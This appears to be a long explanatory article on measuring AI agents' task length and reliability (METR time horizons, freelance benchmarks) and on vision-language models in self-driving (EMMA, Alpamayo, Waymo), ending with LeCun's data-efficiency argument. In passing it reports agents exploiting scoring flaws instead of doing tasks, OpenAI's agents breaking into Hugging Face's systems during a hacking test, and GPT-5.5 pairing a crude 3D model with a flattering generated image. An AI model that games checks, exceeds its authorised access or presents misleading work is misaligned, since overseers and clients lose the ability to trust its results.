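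None of the nine models put any laundry into the washing machine, but all of them got full marks for navigating a warehouse. The robot results show that models with almost the same score on ARC-AGI-3 can differ widely at learning a physical task, and that a near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score is a poor guide to how a model will do at such a task. They don't show that Astra's score came from practice for the test, because the models struggled mostly with grasping objects, which ARC-AGI-3 leaves out by design.

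## How long and how reliably language-model agents can work

An ARC-AGI-3 game is short and has a definite end. Much paid work takes hours or days, and an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. Companies now give some of this work to AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out a task in many steps.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined an agent's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks at which the agent has a 50% success rate.

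### Timing people and testing agents

METR's suite had 228 tasks in early 2026, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person seconds. One task, described by the newsletter Understanding AI, takes a programmer about eight hours and involves adapting trading software to run on graphics chips without losing any of its functions.

METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The professionals are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first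 day, so someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

METR runs each agent six times on every task, with limits on time and computing. A program scores the results. Staff then review suspicious runs, because an agent sometimes exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. If *t* is the time a person needs and *p* is the agent's chance of success, the curve is

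$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta \,\ln\frac{H_{50}}{t},$$

where $H_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals $H_{50}$, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed. The even chance of success applies across tasks of that length, not to each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it looked at the model's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

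### The record from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR (2026) published most of these values in January, when it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
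| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours | Not reliable |

METR added Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates in May 2026. In March it had corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, a small change compared with the 90-fold rise between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. For models released since 2024, it doubled every 89 days, according to the January data.

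METR warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest. Once an agent completes most of the long tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% success at task lengths where METR has almost no data, and the crossing point depends on a few failures. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was already 2.3 times its estimated horizon.

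The human times are uncertain for shorter tasks too. METR averages only successful attempts, which makes a task look quicker than it is if many people failed at it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking failures into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the usual difference between one person and another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rate of progress is better established than any single model's horizon. That rate could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are.

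On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new assessment with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new suite lets METR measure longer horizons, but most of its human times are estimates, so the "week" is a much rougher figure than the 3.5 minutes for GPT-4.

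### From 50% to 99%

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, so METR also calculates 80% horizons. On the original suite, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

Those two values determine the curve. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} \approx 0.585.$$

At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1, which gives

$$H_{99} = 289 \times e^{-\ln 99/0.585} \approx 0.11 \text{ minutes},$$

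or about 7 seconds. By this calculation, an agent that completes half of all five-hour tasks is 99% reliable only on tasks that a person finishes almost at once.

This extrapolation is only an illustration. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result. If the scoring program wrongly rejected correct work on one task in 50, no agent could reach 99%. The extrapolation is also very sensitive to the 80% horizon. Doubling that from 27 to 54 minutes would make the 99% horizon ten times as long, at 67 seconds.

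The curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. A single slope can't describe that range well, and the range includes the 27-minute figure.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of success then halves with every additional $H_{50}$:

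$$p(t) = 2^{-t/H_{50}}.$$

For a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, this formula gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. It also gives an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times what METR found, so it fits Opus 4.5 poorly. But the two formulas have the same 50% horizon and their 99% horizons differ by a factor of almost 40, so we can infer little about high reliability from a 50% horizon.

METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the others. If it doubled every four months, it would reach an eight-hour day in about four years from a starting point of 7 seconds, or in a little over two years from 4 minutes. Forecasts of when agents could do a day's work unsupervised therefore depend heavily on the high-reliability part of the curve, which nobody has measured.

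People fail at METR's tasks too, so a fixed standard of 99% may be unfair. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the people METR hired. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The analysis suggests that models would reach human level on this measure in 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty. The comparison is reasonable if the alternative to an agent is a new freelancer, but an employer with experienced staff should expect more from an agent.

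### A failed task is not like a crash

Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or one in about 1.5 million miles. In California, they drive about 8 miles per ride, including miles without a passenger, so at that rate there would be one injury crash in about 180,000 rides. Opus 4.5 failed one in five software tasks that take a person 27 minutes. By these figures, the agent looks tens of thousands of times less reliable than the cars.

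METR's tests and Waymo's crash record count different kinds of failure. In METR's tests, an agent fails when its work is wrong or unfinished, which usually harms nobody. Waymo's crash record doesn't include a car that stops in front of some cones and waits for advice, although that car has also failed to do its job alone.

A trip that needed human help is the closer counterpart to a failed task. Waymo's cars made about 4 remote-assistance stops for every 100 rides in California, so at least 96% of rides had none. Eight miles of city driving might take half an hour. For work of about that length, the car needs help at most 4 times in 100, while Opus 4.5 fails about 20 times in 100, or about five times as often.

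The remaining gap is partly due to different working conditions. A Waymo car repeats a similar job within its operating limits, in an area that engineers have already mapped, while an agent in METR's tests gets a different problem each time. The car can also ask for advice and then finish the ride. METR (2026) notes that its tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, so an agent that gets stuck fails. Newer models also have longer 80% horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the figure for Claude Mythos Preview at about 4 hours.

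Agents can do damage, as cars can when they crash. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. A time horizon doesn't measure how much harm an agent does, whether it fails or succeeds at its task. Before giving an agent access to its records, a hospital would want to know how often such agents delete or leak data, and it would need far more than METR's roughly 1,000 runs per model to find out. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a harmful mistake would show only that the rate of such mistakes is probably below 3 in 1,000 runs.

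### Agents in AI research

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security. The successful tasks therefore included many that an agent might not have finished alone.

According to OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of unaided agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

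Averages don't show the large differences between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from the same update, as reported in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Work given to OpenAI's agents | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
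| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the models improved. If they now choose harder tasks, the agents have improved more than these figures suggest.

METR's new results put Astra's 50% horizon at about a working week, but OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on the work employees assign than on the tasks in METR's original suite. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon for real tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating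 from METR's chart gives horizons 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI.

Part of that gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR's times are for people new to a project, and Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI and Google estimate how long their own staff would take, a ten-hour METR task could be a one-hour task for them, which would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. The rest probably comes from differences in the tasks. METR's original tasks come with complete instructions and are scored by a program, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result.

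METR's November suite includes some work of this kind. In one task, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, although the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are only a few such tasks, so they give little indication of how quickly models are improving at this kind of work.

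Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on complete research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two projects are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that an agent can complete a project without producing research that specialists accept.

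These models are no longer the newest, but none of the six models that Epoch AI tested in November on tasks from its own work met the standard it expects of employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. It consists of 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. People compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and a project counts as automated only if the agent's version is at least as good.

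When the index appeared, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Fable 5 still fell short of the professional's work on more than four in five projects. These results don't include the newer Astra and Fable 5.2, which may do better.

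An agent's success rate on the index stays flat or rises slightly as the projects get longer for people, so these results don't give a time horizon, the project length at which the success rate falls to 50%. Agents can finish some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons in other fields, including self-driving, with less robust data. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

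A 40-hour horizon measured on software tasks applies to that kind of work, just as a Level 4 car's safety record applies to the roads where the company measured it. It is therefore no evidence that an agent can do a week of an architect's work.

### When mistakes are cheap

An agent that fails half the time can still be well worth using. A driver can't undo a crash, but a programmer can run some tests, discard bad code and try again. Suppose a person needs *T* hours to do a task, takes *c* hours to check an agent's attempt, and has to do the task from scratch if the attempt is bad. Delegating saves time on average if

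$$c + (1-p)T < T, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c < pT.$$

If an agent succeeds 35% of the time, it makes sense to give it a four-hour task when checking the result takes less than 84 minutes, leaving aside the cost of running the agent. Many tests of computer code, for example, take seconds.

OpenAI's researchers act as though this is true of their work. In October, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents' work a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 employees, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. That choice was hypothetical, so it is weaker evidence than the daily use.

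METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October and found something similar. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, although staff used the models mainly as assistants. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. If the estimate is roughly right, though, agents can have a large effect without working alone or reliably.

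Retrying helps only on tasks the agent has some chance of completing. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 didn't have an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt. If it had, five attempts would have produced at least one success 97% of the time. If it instead always succeeded on a third of tasks, never on another third and half the time on the rest, one attempt would still succeed 50% of the time, but five would raise this only to 66%.

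Repeated attempts can also help reveal errors, since answers that disagree can't all be right. On a test that involves finding figures in real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). On the other questions, a user might notice that the answers varied, but would have no such warning if the model gave the same wrong answer five times.

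Freelance work can be hard to check. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human ratings of older models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. The judge has to open a design in professional software and inspect it closely, which current agents do badly. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, misshapen 3D model of a bathroom, but it also used an image generator to make an attractive picture that would have persuaded a client who looked at nothing else to accept the work.

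## Language models used for driving

A car that acts on a false description of the road can't try again, as an agent writing code can. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, made this point in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," he said, meaning that they produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Waymo's driving system still includes such a model because driving data omit many situations. For example, a fleet may never have recorded a burning lorry, but a model can learn about fires from text and pictures on the internet.

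Engineers call a language model that accepts images a vision-language model, or VLM. They hope the model's general knowledge will help a car in situations missing from its driving data.

### From pictures to a path

Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, turned a small version of Google's Gemini into a driving model by treating a path as text. The model receives pictures from cameras around the car, an instruction such as "go straight", and the car's recent positions written as numbers. It answers with 25 pairs of coordinates, one for every fifth of a second over the next five seconds. In one example the car is moving at about 4 metres per second. The answer starts with "0.83, 0.01", which means 83 centimetres ahead and 1 centimetre to the side, and ends almost 32 metres ahead.

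The model writes this answer one piece at a time, as it would write a sentence. If *T* is the text it receives, *V* the images and $o_1, \dots, o_n$ the pieces of the answer *O*, then

$$P(O \mid T, V) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(o_i \mid o_1, \dots, o_{i-1}, T, V).$$

Recorded drives supply the right answers for training, as they do for Tesla's network. Waymo had 24 million recorded scenes from about 203,000 hours (23 years) of driving.

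Hwang and colleagues also trained the same network twice on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, starting once from Gemini's parameters and once from random ones. Over the next three seconds, the path predicted by the Gemini version was on average 0.32 metres from the recorded one, compared with 0.37 metres for the other version. Gemini's earlier training therefore reduced the error by about 14%.

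That is a clean comparison, but nuScenes consists mostly of easy driving. A program that used only the car's own past motion, with no view of the road, had an error of 0.35 metres, lower than that of the random-start version. The same comparison on rare scenes would be far more informative, but *EMMA* offers only selected examples, such as a planned path in which the car slows for a squirrel although nobody had trained the model to detect squirrels.

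One of its experiments is relevant to the closed lanes that have caused problems for Waymo's cars. People looked at a picture and judged whether the road ahead was temporarily blocked, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". The first version of the model did better than people when the researchers counted "unsure" as a mistake, but worse when they left out the pictures that people had marked "unsure". Longer training on road layouts then improved the model. Counting "unsure" as a mistake is harsh, because a driver who is unsure can slow down and look again.

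All of these results come from recorded driving. The model never controlled a car.

### What a written rationale adds

Hwang and colleagues trained another version to write a short rationale along with each path. The rationale describes the scene, where important objects are and what they are doing, and gives a decision such as "Brake, then keep low speed." Other software produced the training examples, so people did not have to write them.

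The full rationale improved the paths by 6.7%. Describing the weather and the road added nothing. Listing the important objects added 1.5%, stating the decision added 3.0%, and the two together added 5.7%.

The order in which the model wrote the rationale and the path made no significant difference. A rationale written after the path can't have influenced it, so most of the gain probably came from training. Training a network to name the cyclist ahead rewards it for learning what cyclists look like and how they behave. When time is short, the car could use the path and stop the model before it writes the rationale.

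But this also makes the rationale weaker evidence of why the model chose the path. Hwang and colleagues found that the rationale and the path usually agree but could not guarantee it. A model might write that a pedestrian is about to cross and then produce a path at constant speed. Software can catch this mismatch by calculating the speeds along the path and comparing them with the stated decision. This check doesn't catch false descriptions, because if the model writes that a closed lane is open and then drives into it, the path matches the words.

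### Nvidia's Alpamayo models

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, attributes some of these problems to the explanations used to train earlier models. Many were vague, such as advice to be cautious. Others gave irrelevant causes like sunny weather. Some mentioned events that had not happened yet, because the labellers could see the whole clip. Nvidia built a new set of explanations, each linking a specific driving decision to evidence visible at the time.

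The model also produces its path differently from EMMA. A text model could write coordinates that make the car jump sideways. In Alpamayo-R1, a separate part of the network chooses an acceleration $a_i$ and a curvature $\kappa_i$ for each tenth of a second. In simplified form, the car's speed *v* and heading $\theta$ then follow from

$$v_{i+1} = v_i + a_i\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta_{i+1} = \theta_i + \kappa_i v_i\,\Delta t,$$

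and its positions follow from those. Every path is therefore one that a car could roughly drive.

Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult recorded cases than a version that produced only paths. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. Nvidia also rewarded the model during training when its reasoning matched its path, which improved consistency by 37%. This gain is relative, so the reasoning and path could still often disagree. If they had agreed 60% of the time at first, they would now agree 82% of the time.

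Nvidia also tested the model in a car on city streets, where it took 99 milliseconds to respond. That is quick enough for ordinary driving, since a car at 30 miles per hour travels 1.3 metres in that time. The response time doesn't measure how safely the car drove.

The newest model in the family, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, compared with 10 billion for its predecessor, Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. It needs more than 70 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre chip, and Nvidia intends it for training smaller models that can run in cars. Its results come from recorded and simulated driving.

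| Test | Alpamayo 1 Nano | Alpamayo 1.5 Nano | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path error on difficult recorded scenes (lower is better) | 1.22 m | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
| Score in simulation (higher is better) | 0.73 | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

The path error makes the model look better than it is, because the model proposes six paths and the test counts only the one closest to the recording. A car has to follow one path, chosen before the best one is known. The last increase in model size also helped very little. The path error fell by half a percent, and the two simulation scores have overlapping margins of error.

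Another of Nvidia's tests gives better evidence that general knowledge helps. It scores how well a model reasons about driving scenes unlike those in Nvidia's training data, but it doesn't involve steering. Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 and GPT-5.5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, scored 0.502, according to Nvidia. A model trained mainly on other data can evidently interpret an unusual street scene better than one trained on about 115,000 hours of driving video.

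### A test on rare scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that requires models to produce a path in scenes chosen because they are rare. Its 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, come from Waymo's driving logs. The researchers used hand-written rules and a language model to search the logs for 11 categories of scene, including construction, debris, and emergency vehicles blocking the road. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, the search kept 6,888 miles. People then rejected about 70% of that, leaving around 0.03% of the original distance.

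For each clip, trained raters picked the moment when the car had to make an important decision. An existing program proposed up to 64 paths from that moment, and software narrowed these to about a dozen. The raters chose three, including at least one good one, and scored each out of 10. They took off 2 points for a problem with safety, the law or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or poor progress.

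A system under test sees the clip up to the chosen moment and proposes its own path. The test compares this with each rated path three and five seconds ahead. If the rated path has score *s*, and the system's path differs from it by $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ along the road and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ across it, the system receives

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(r-1,\,0)}, \qquad r = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}}, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right),$$

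where the $\tau$ terms are the permitted differences. At 25 miles per hour or more, these are 4 metres along the road and 1 metre across it after three seconds. A path 1.2 metres to the side of a perfect one would earn 6.3 points at that moment. The system keeps the best of its three comparisons.

No clip scores below 4, even if the car turns right when every rated path turns left. Scores therefore range from 4 to 10, and a score near 8 is about two-thirds of the way up that range. Xu and colleagues compared six systems whose developers had published a report.

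| System | Main method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Language model | 7.986 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion (refines random noise into a path) | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | Language model | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | Language model | 7.556 |
| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | 7.543 |

These are scores from 2025. Researchers have continued to work with the scenes, as in *HERMES* (2026), so newer systems may have done better.

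Poutine, a language model, came first, but UniPlan, which is not one, beat the other two language models. Poutine had an advantage unrelated to general knowledge, because its developers used the test's scoring rule as the reward in training. Xu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning lets language models benefit more from extra driving data. Their table gives this little support, since AutoVLA learned from three sets of recordings and scored below HMVLM, which learned from one. The systems differ in too many ways for the ranking to show what general knowledge contributes.

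The test is also easier than real driving because Xu and colleagues told raters to choose a moment when the car had already begun to react, and every system receives the car's recent speed and acceleration. If the car has started to brake, the system can continue braking without having noticed the hazard. Nothing in the test responds to the path the system proposes, because realistically simulating what the cameras would see next would have taken too many resources. Xu and colleagues report no score for a human driver, so the test can't show how close these systems are to human level.

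### Waymo's fast and slow parts

EMMA remained a research prototype. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a later foundation model now controls Waymo's commercial fleet. Waymo trains this model end to end, as Tesla and the British company Wayve train theirs, but keeps some separate components that a single network would not have.

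Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with a fast part that combines camera, lidar and radar data. A slow part, a vision-language model (VLM) trained using Gemini, works from camera images. Both feed a third part, which predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the next lane is physically clear, the fast part may detect nothing in the way, but the VLM can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.

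According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company divides the work because VLMs are too slow to control a car and judge space poorly on their own. A car at 65 miles per hour covers 58 metres in two seconds. A VLM that took that long to answer could still help with a fire visible from 200 metres away, but not with a child running into the road.

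Computing power is a further constraint. Waymo's largest models are too large to run in the car, so the company trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their answers. Waymo says the students keep the large models' superior performance. That is hardest to be sure of in rare situations, such as encounters with burning vehicles, because a student can match the larger model on nearly every example and still do worse in those situations.

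A separate layer of software checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. The check should stop many dangerous paths, including some that result from a VLM's false description. It offers less protection when the VLM misses something, because a path into an empty lane can look safe and legal if no part of the software has detected that the lane is closed.

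Waymo's cars are the only ones here with a long public record on real roads, but that record doesn't isolate the VLM's contribution. Waymo has described how the VLM should help but hasn't given crash or error rates for the same cars with and without it. Waymo had already announced this design before the freeway closures of 2026. Closures are the sort of situation the VLM was meant to help with, since an empty lane behind cones, like the lane beside a burning vehicle, is one the car could drive in but shouldn't. The VLM did not make the cars reliable at closures, perhaps because it failed to recognise them, or because its answers arrived too late or carried too little weight. It may still have prevented many other mistakes that nobody outside Waymo has heard about.

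### Inventing rare scenes

General knowledge can also help before the car reaches the road. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a "world model" that generates driving scenes for simulation. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos, so it can produce things Waymo's fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo trained the model further to generate lidar data that match the pictures.

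Engineers can control a scene by changing how the Waymo car drives, rearranging the road and the other traffic, or describing the weather and time of day in words. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded there.

Waymo's announcement doesn't include a measure of how closely these scenes match reality, and for some of them a comparison would be difficult. The network learned about elephants from two-dimensional video, so the lidar data it generates for one are partly a guess. Water is a more practical concern because a still surface can reflect laser pulses away from the car, so a real flood may return few echoes. If the generated floods returned many echoes, the driving software could learn to identify floods by a signal that real ones don't give.

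The effect on safety estimates could be large. Let *u* be the share of real situations that the simulator gets wrong in some way that matters, *f* the car's failure rate in the situations it gets right, and *g* the failure rate in the others. The overall failure rate is

$$(1-u)f + ug.$$

With invented values of 0.1% for *f*, 5% for *u* and 20% for *g*, the car would fail about 1.1% of the time, eleven times the rate found in simulation. Running a billion more scenes would make the estimate of *f* more precise, but *u* and *g* would remain unknown.

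However accurate its pictures are, a simulator also needs a way to judge what the car does. Waymo's February examples included a flooded street, but the car that drove into a flood in April had already detected the water. A simulator can correct a bad choice like that only if something marks it as wrong. Waymo uses an AI system called the Critic for this. The driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model. If that model interprets a row of cones incorrectly, the car may drive through the cones, the simulator may show traffic doing the same, and the Critic may not mark this as wrong.

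Real events can be used to check all three. Waymo could recreate the closures its cars entered in May, run the software the cars were using at the time, and see whether the simulated cars enter them too. If the simulated cars stopped safely at the cones, the simulator would be missing whatever caused the real cars to enter.

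## How much data people and machines need to learn

Waymo simulates elephants in the road because its cars have never recorded one. A teenager on a first driving lesson has probably never seen one there either, but would know to brake. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and co-founder of AMI Labs, has based a well-known argument on such differences between people and machines.

### LeCun's argument

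LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. He adds that AI systems can pass the bar exam, but nobody has built a Level 5 car. Machines have also had far more driving practice than a teenager. In *Learning From Observation*, LeCun estimated that systems that imitate human drivers need hundreds of thousands of hours of practice, and systems that learn by trial and error need millions.

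He thinks people use a mental model of the world to predict what their actions will do, and he concludes that machines lack such a model. With it, a learner driver can predict what would happen if they drove off a cliff without having to try it.

The argument is about sample efficiency, the amount of experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A fair comparison also requires knowing what each learner could do at the start and how good each became, and the 20-hour figure includes neither. When Meta AI (2022) presented LeCun's argument, it added that the best systems still couldn't drive as reliably as people. Waymo's crash record shows that this is no longer true on surface streets, though the point about Level 5 still holds.

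### Hours, miles and words

A learner who practices for 20 hours at an average of 25 miles per hour drives 500 miles. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles equal the practice of about 540,000 such learners, and the 10 billion miles that Tesla's customers have driven with FSD equal the practice of 20 million.

These totals are only a rough guide to the amount of training data, since Tesla, for example, trains on a small selection of clips. The recordings used to train EMMA, Waymo's research model, are a better measure. They last about 203,000 hours, or 10,000 times as long as a learner driver's practice.

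The gap is wider for language. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. That makes 26 to 91 million by age 13, in line with the 100-million-word limit in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). LeCun puts the training data of a typical large language model at 30 trillion tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word), or about 20 trillion words, which is at least 200,000 times as many as a child hears by age 13.

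The table converts words and driving to terabytes (trillions of bytes) so that they can be compared. It uses LeCun's assumptions: 1.5 tokens per word, 3 bytes per token, and 2 million optic nerve fibres that each carry 1 byte a second. It also uses his figure of 16,000 waking hours for a child's first four years, and assumes 14 waking hours a day after that. An hour of driving counts the same as an hour of human sight, although a car's cameras record much more.

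| Experience | Amount | Terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Words a child hears by age 13 | Under 100 million words | Under 0.00045 |
| A learner's driving practice | 20 hours | 0.14 |
| Text for a typical large language model | 30 trillion tokens | 90 |
| Everything a child has seen by age 4 | 16,000 hours | 110 |
| Everything a person has seen by age 16 | 77,000 hours | 550 |
| EMMA's driving recordings | 203,000 hours | 1,500 |
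| Waymo's driverless miles to June 2026 | 10.9 million hours | 78,000 |

The figures for sight are very uncertain. In a lecture, LeCun (2024) assumed that each nerve fibre carries 10 bytes a second and concluded that a four-year-old had seen 50 times more data than a language model. His 2026 figures put the child only about 20% ahead, because he cut the rate to 1 byte a second and language models now train on more text. Byte counts are also a poor measure of content, because much of what the eye receives is redundant. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* notes the same of video in general. Counting hours is cruder, but it doesn't require a guess about how much data each nerve fibre carries.

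### What the teenager already knows

By 16, a person has been awake for about 77,000 hours, so 20 hours of driving practice adds less than 0.03%. EMMA's recordings are 10,000 times as long as that practice, but only 2.6 times as long as the teenager's total experience if all waking hours count as training.

That correction probably goes too far, since most of childhood is spent away from traffic, while every hour of Waymo's recordings shows a road. But a child learns that a ball rolling out from behind a parked car may have another child running after it. Years as a passenger and a pedestrian also help. A teenager can also read the highway code, or ask the instructor why everyone stops for a school bus.

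LeCun would accept much of this. He thinks children build their model of the world from real-world data, and he uses the figures for children's sight to argue that human-level AI needs such data too. The 20 hours of driving practice then come after years of learning about the world. On this reading, what people learn carries over to a new task better than what machines learn, but people may not need less data overall.

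Evolution also gave the teenager a head start, though it can't have passed down a large data set. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most 750 megabytes. It could still specify a very good way of learning, found through hundreds of millions of years of trial and error. Waymo's engineers give their cars a head start too, with maps, traffic laws and lidar.

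Sight explains the gap in language less easily, because children born blind also learn to talk. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how much of the gap better methods can close. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), entrants usually train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that the winning models did better than models trained on trillions of words.

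A language model evidently doesn't need trillions of words to do well on those tests, many of which concern grammar. Commercial models also have to know law, chemistry and programming, and no 13-year-old has learned all of that from conversation. Some of the 200,000-fold gap therefore exists because the models learn things the child doesn't know. But Warstadt and colleagues found that language models trained on far more data than a child gets still did worse than people on many tests.

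### How good a new driver is

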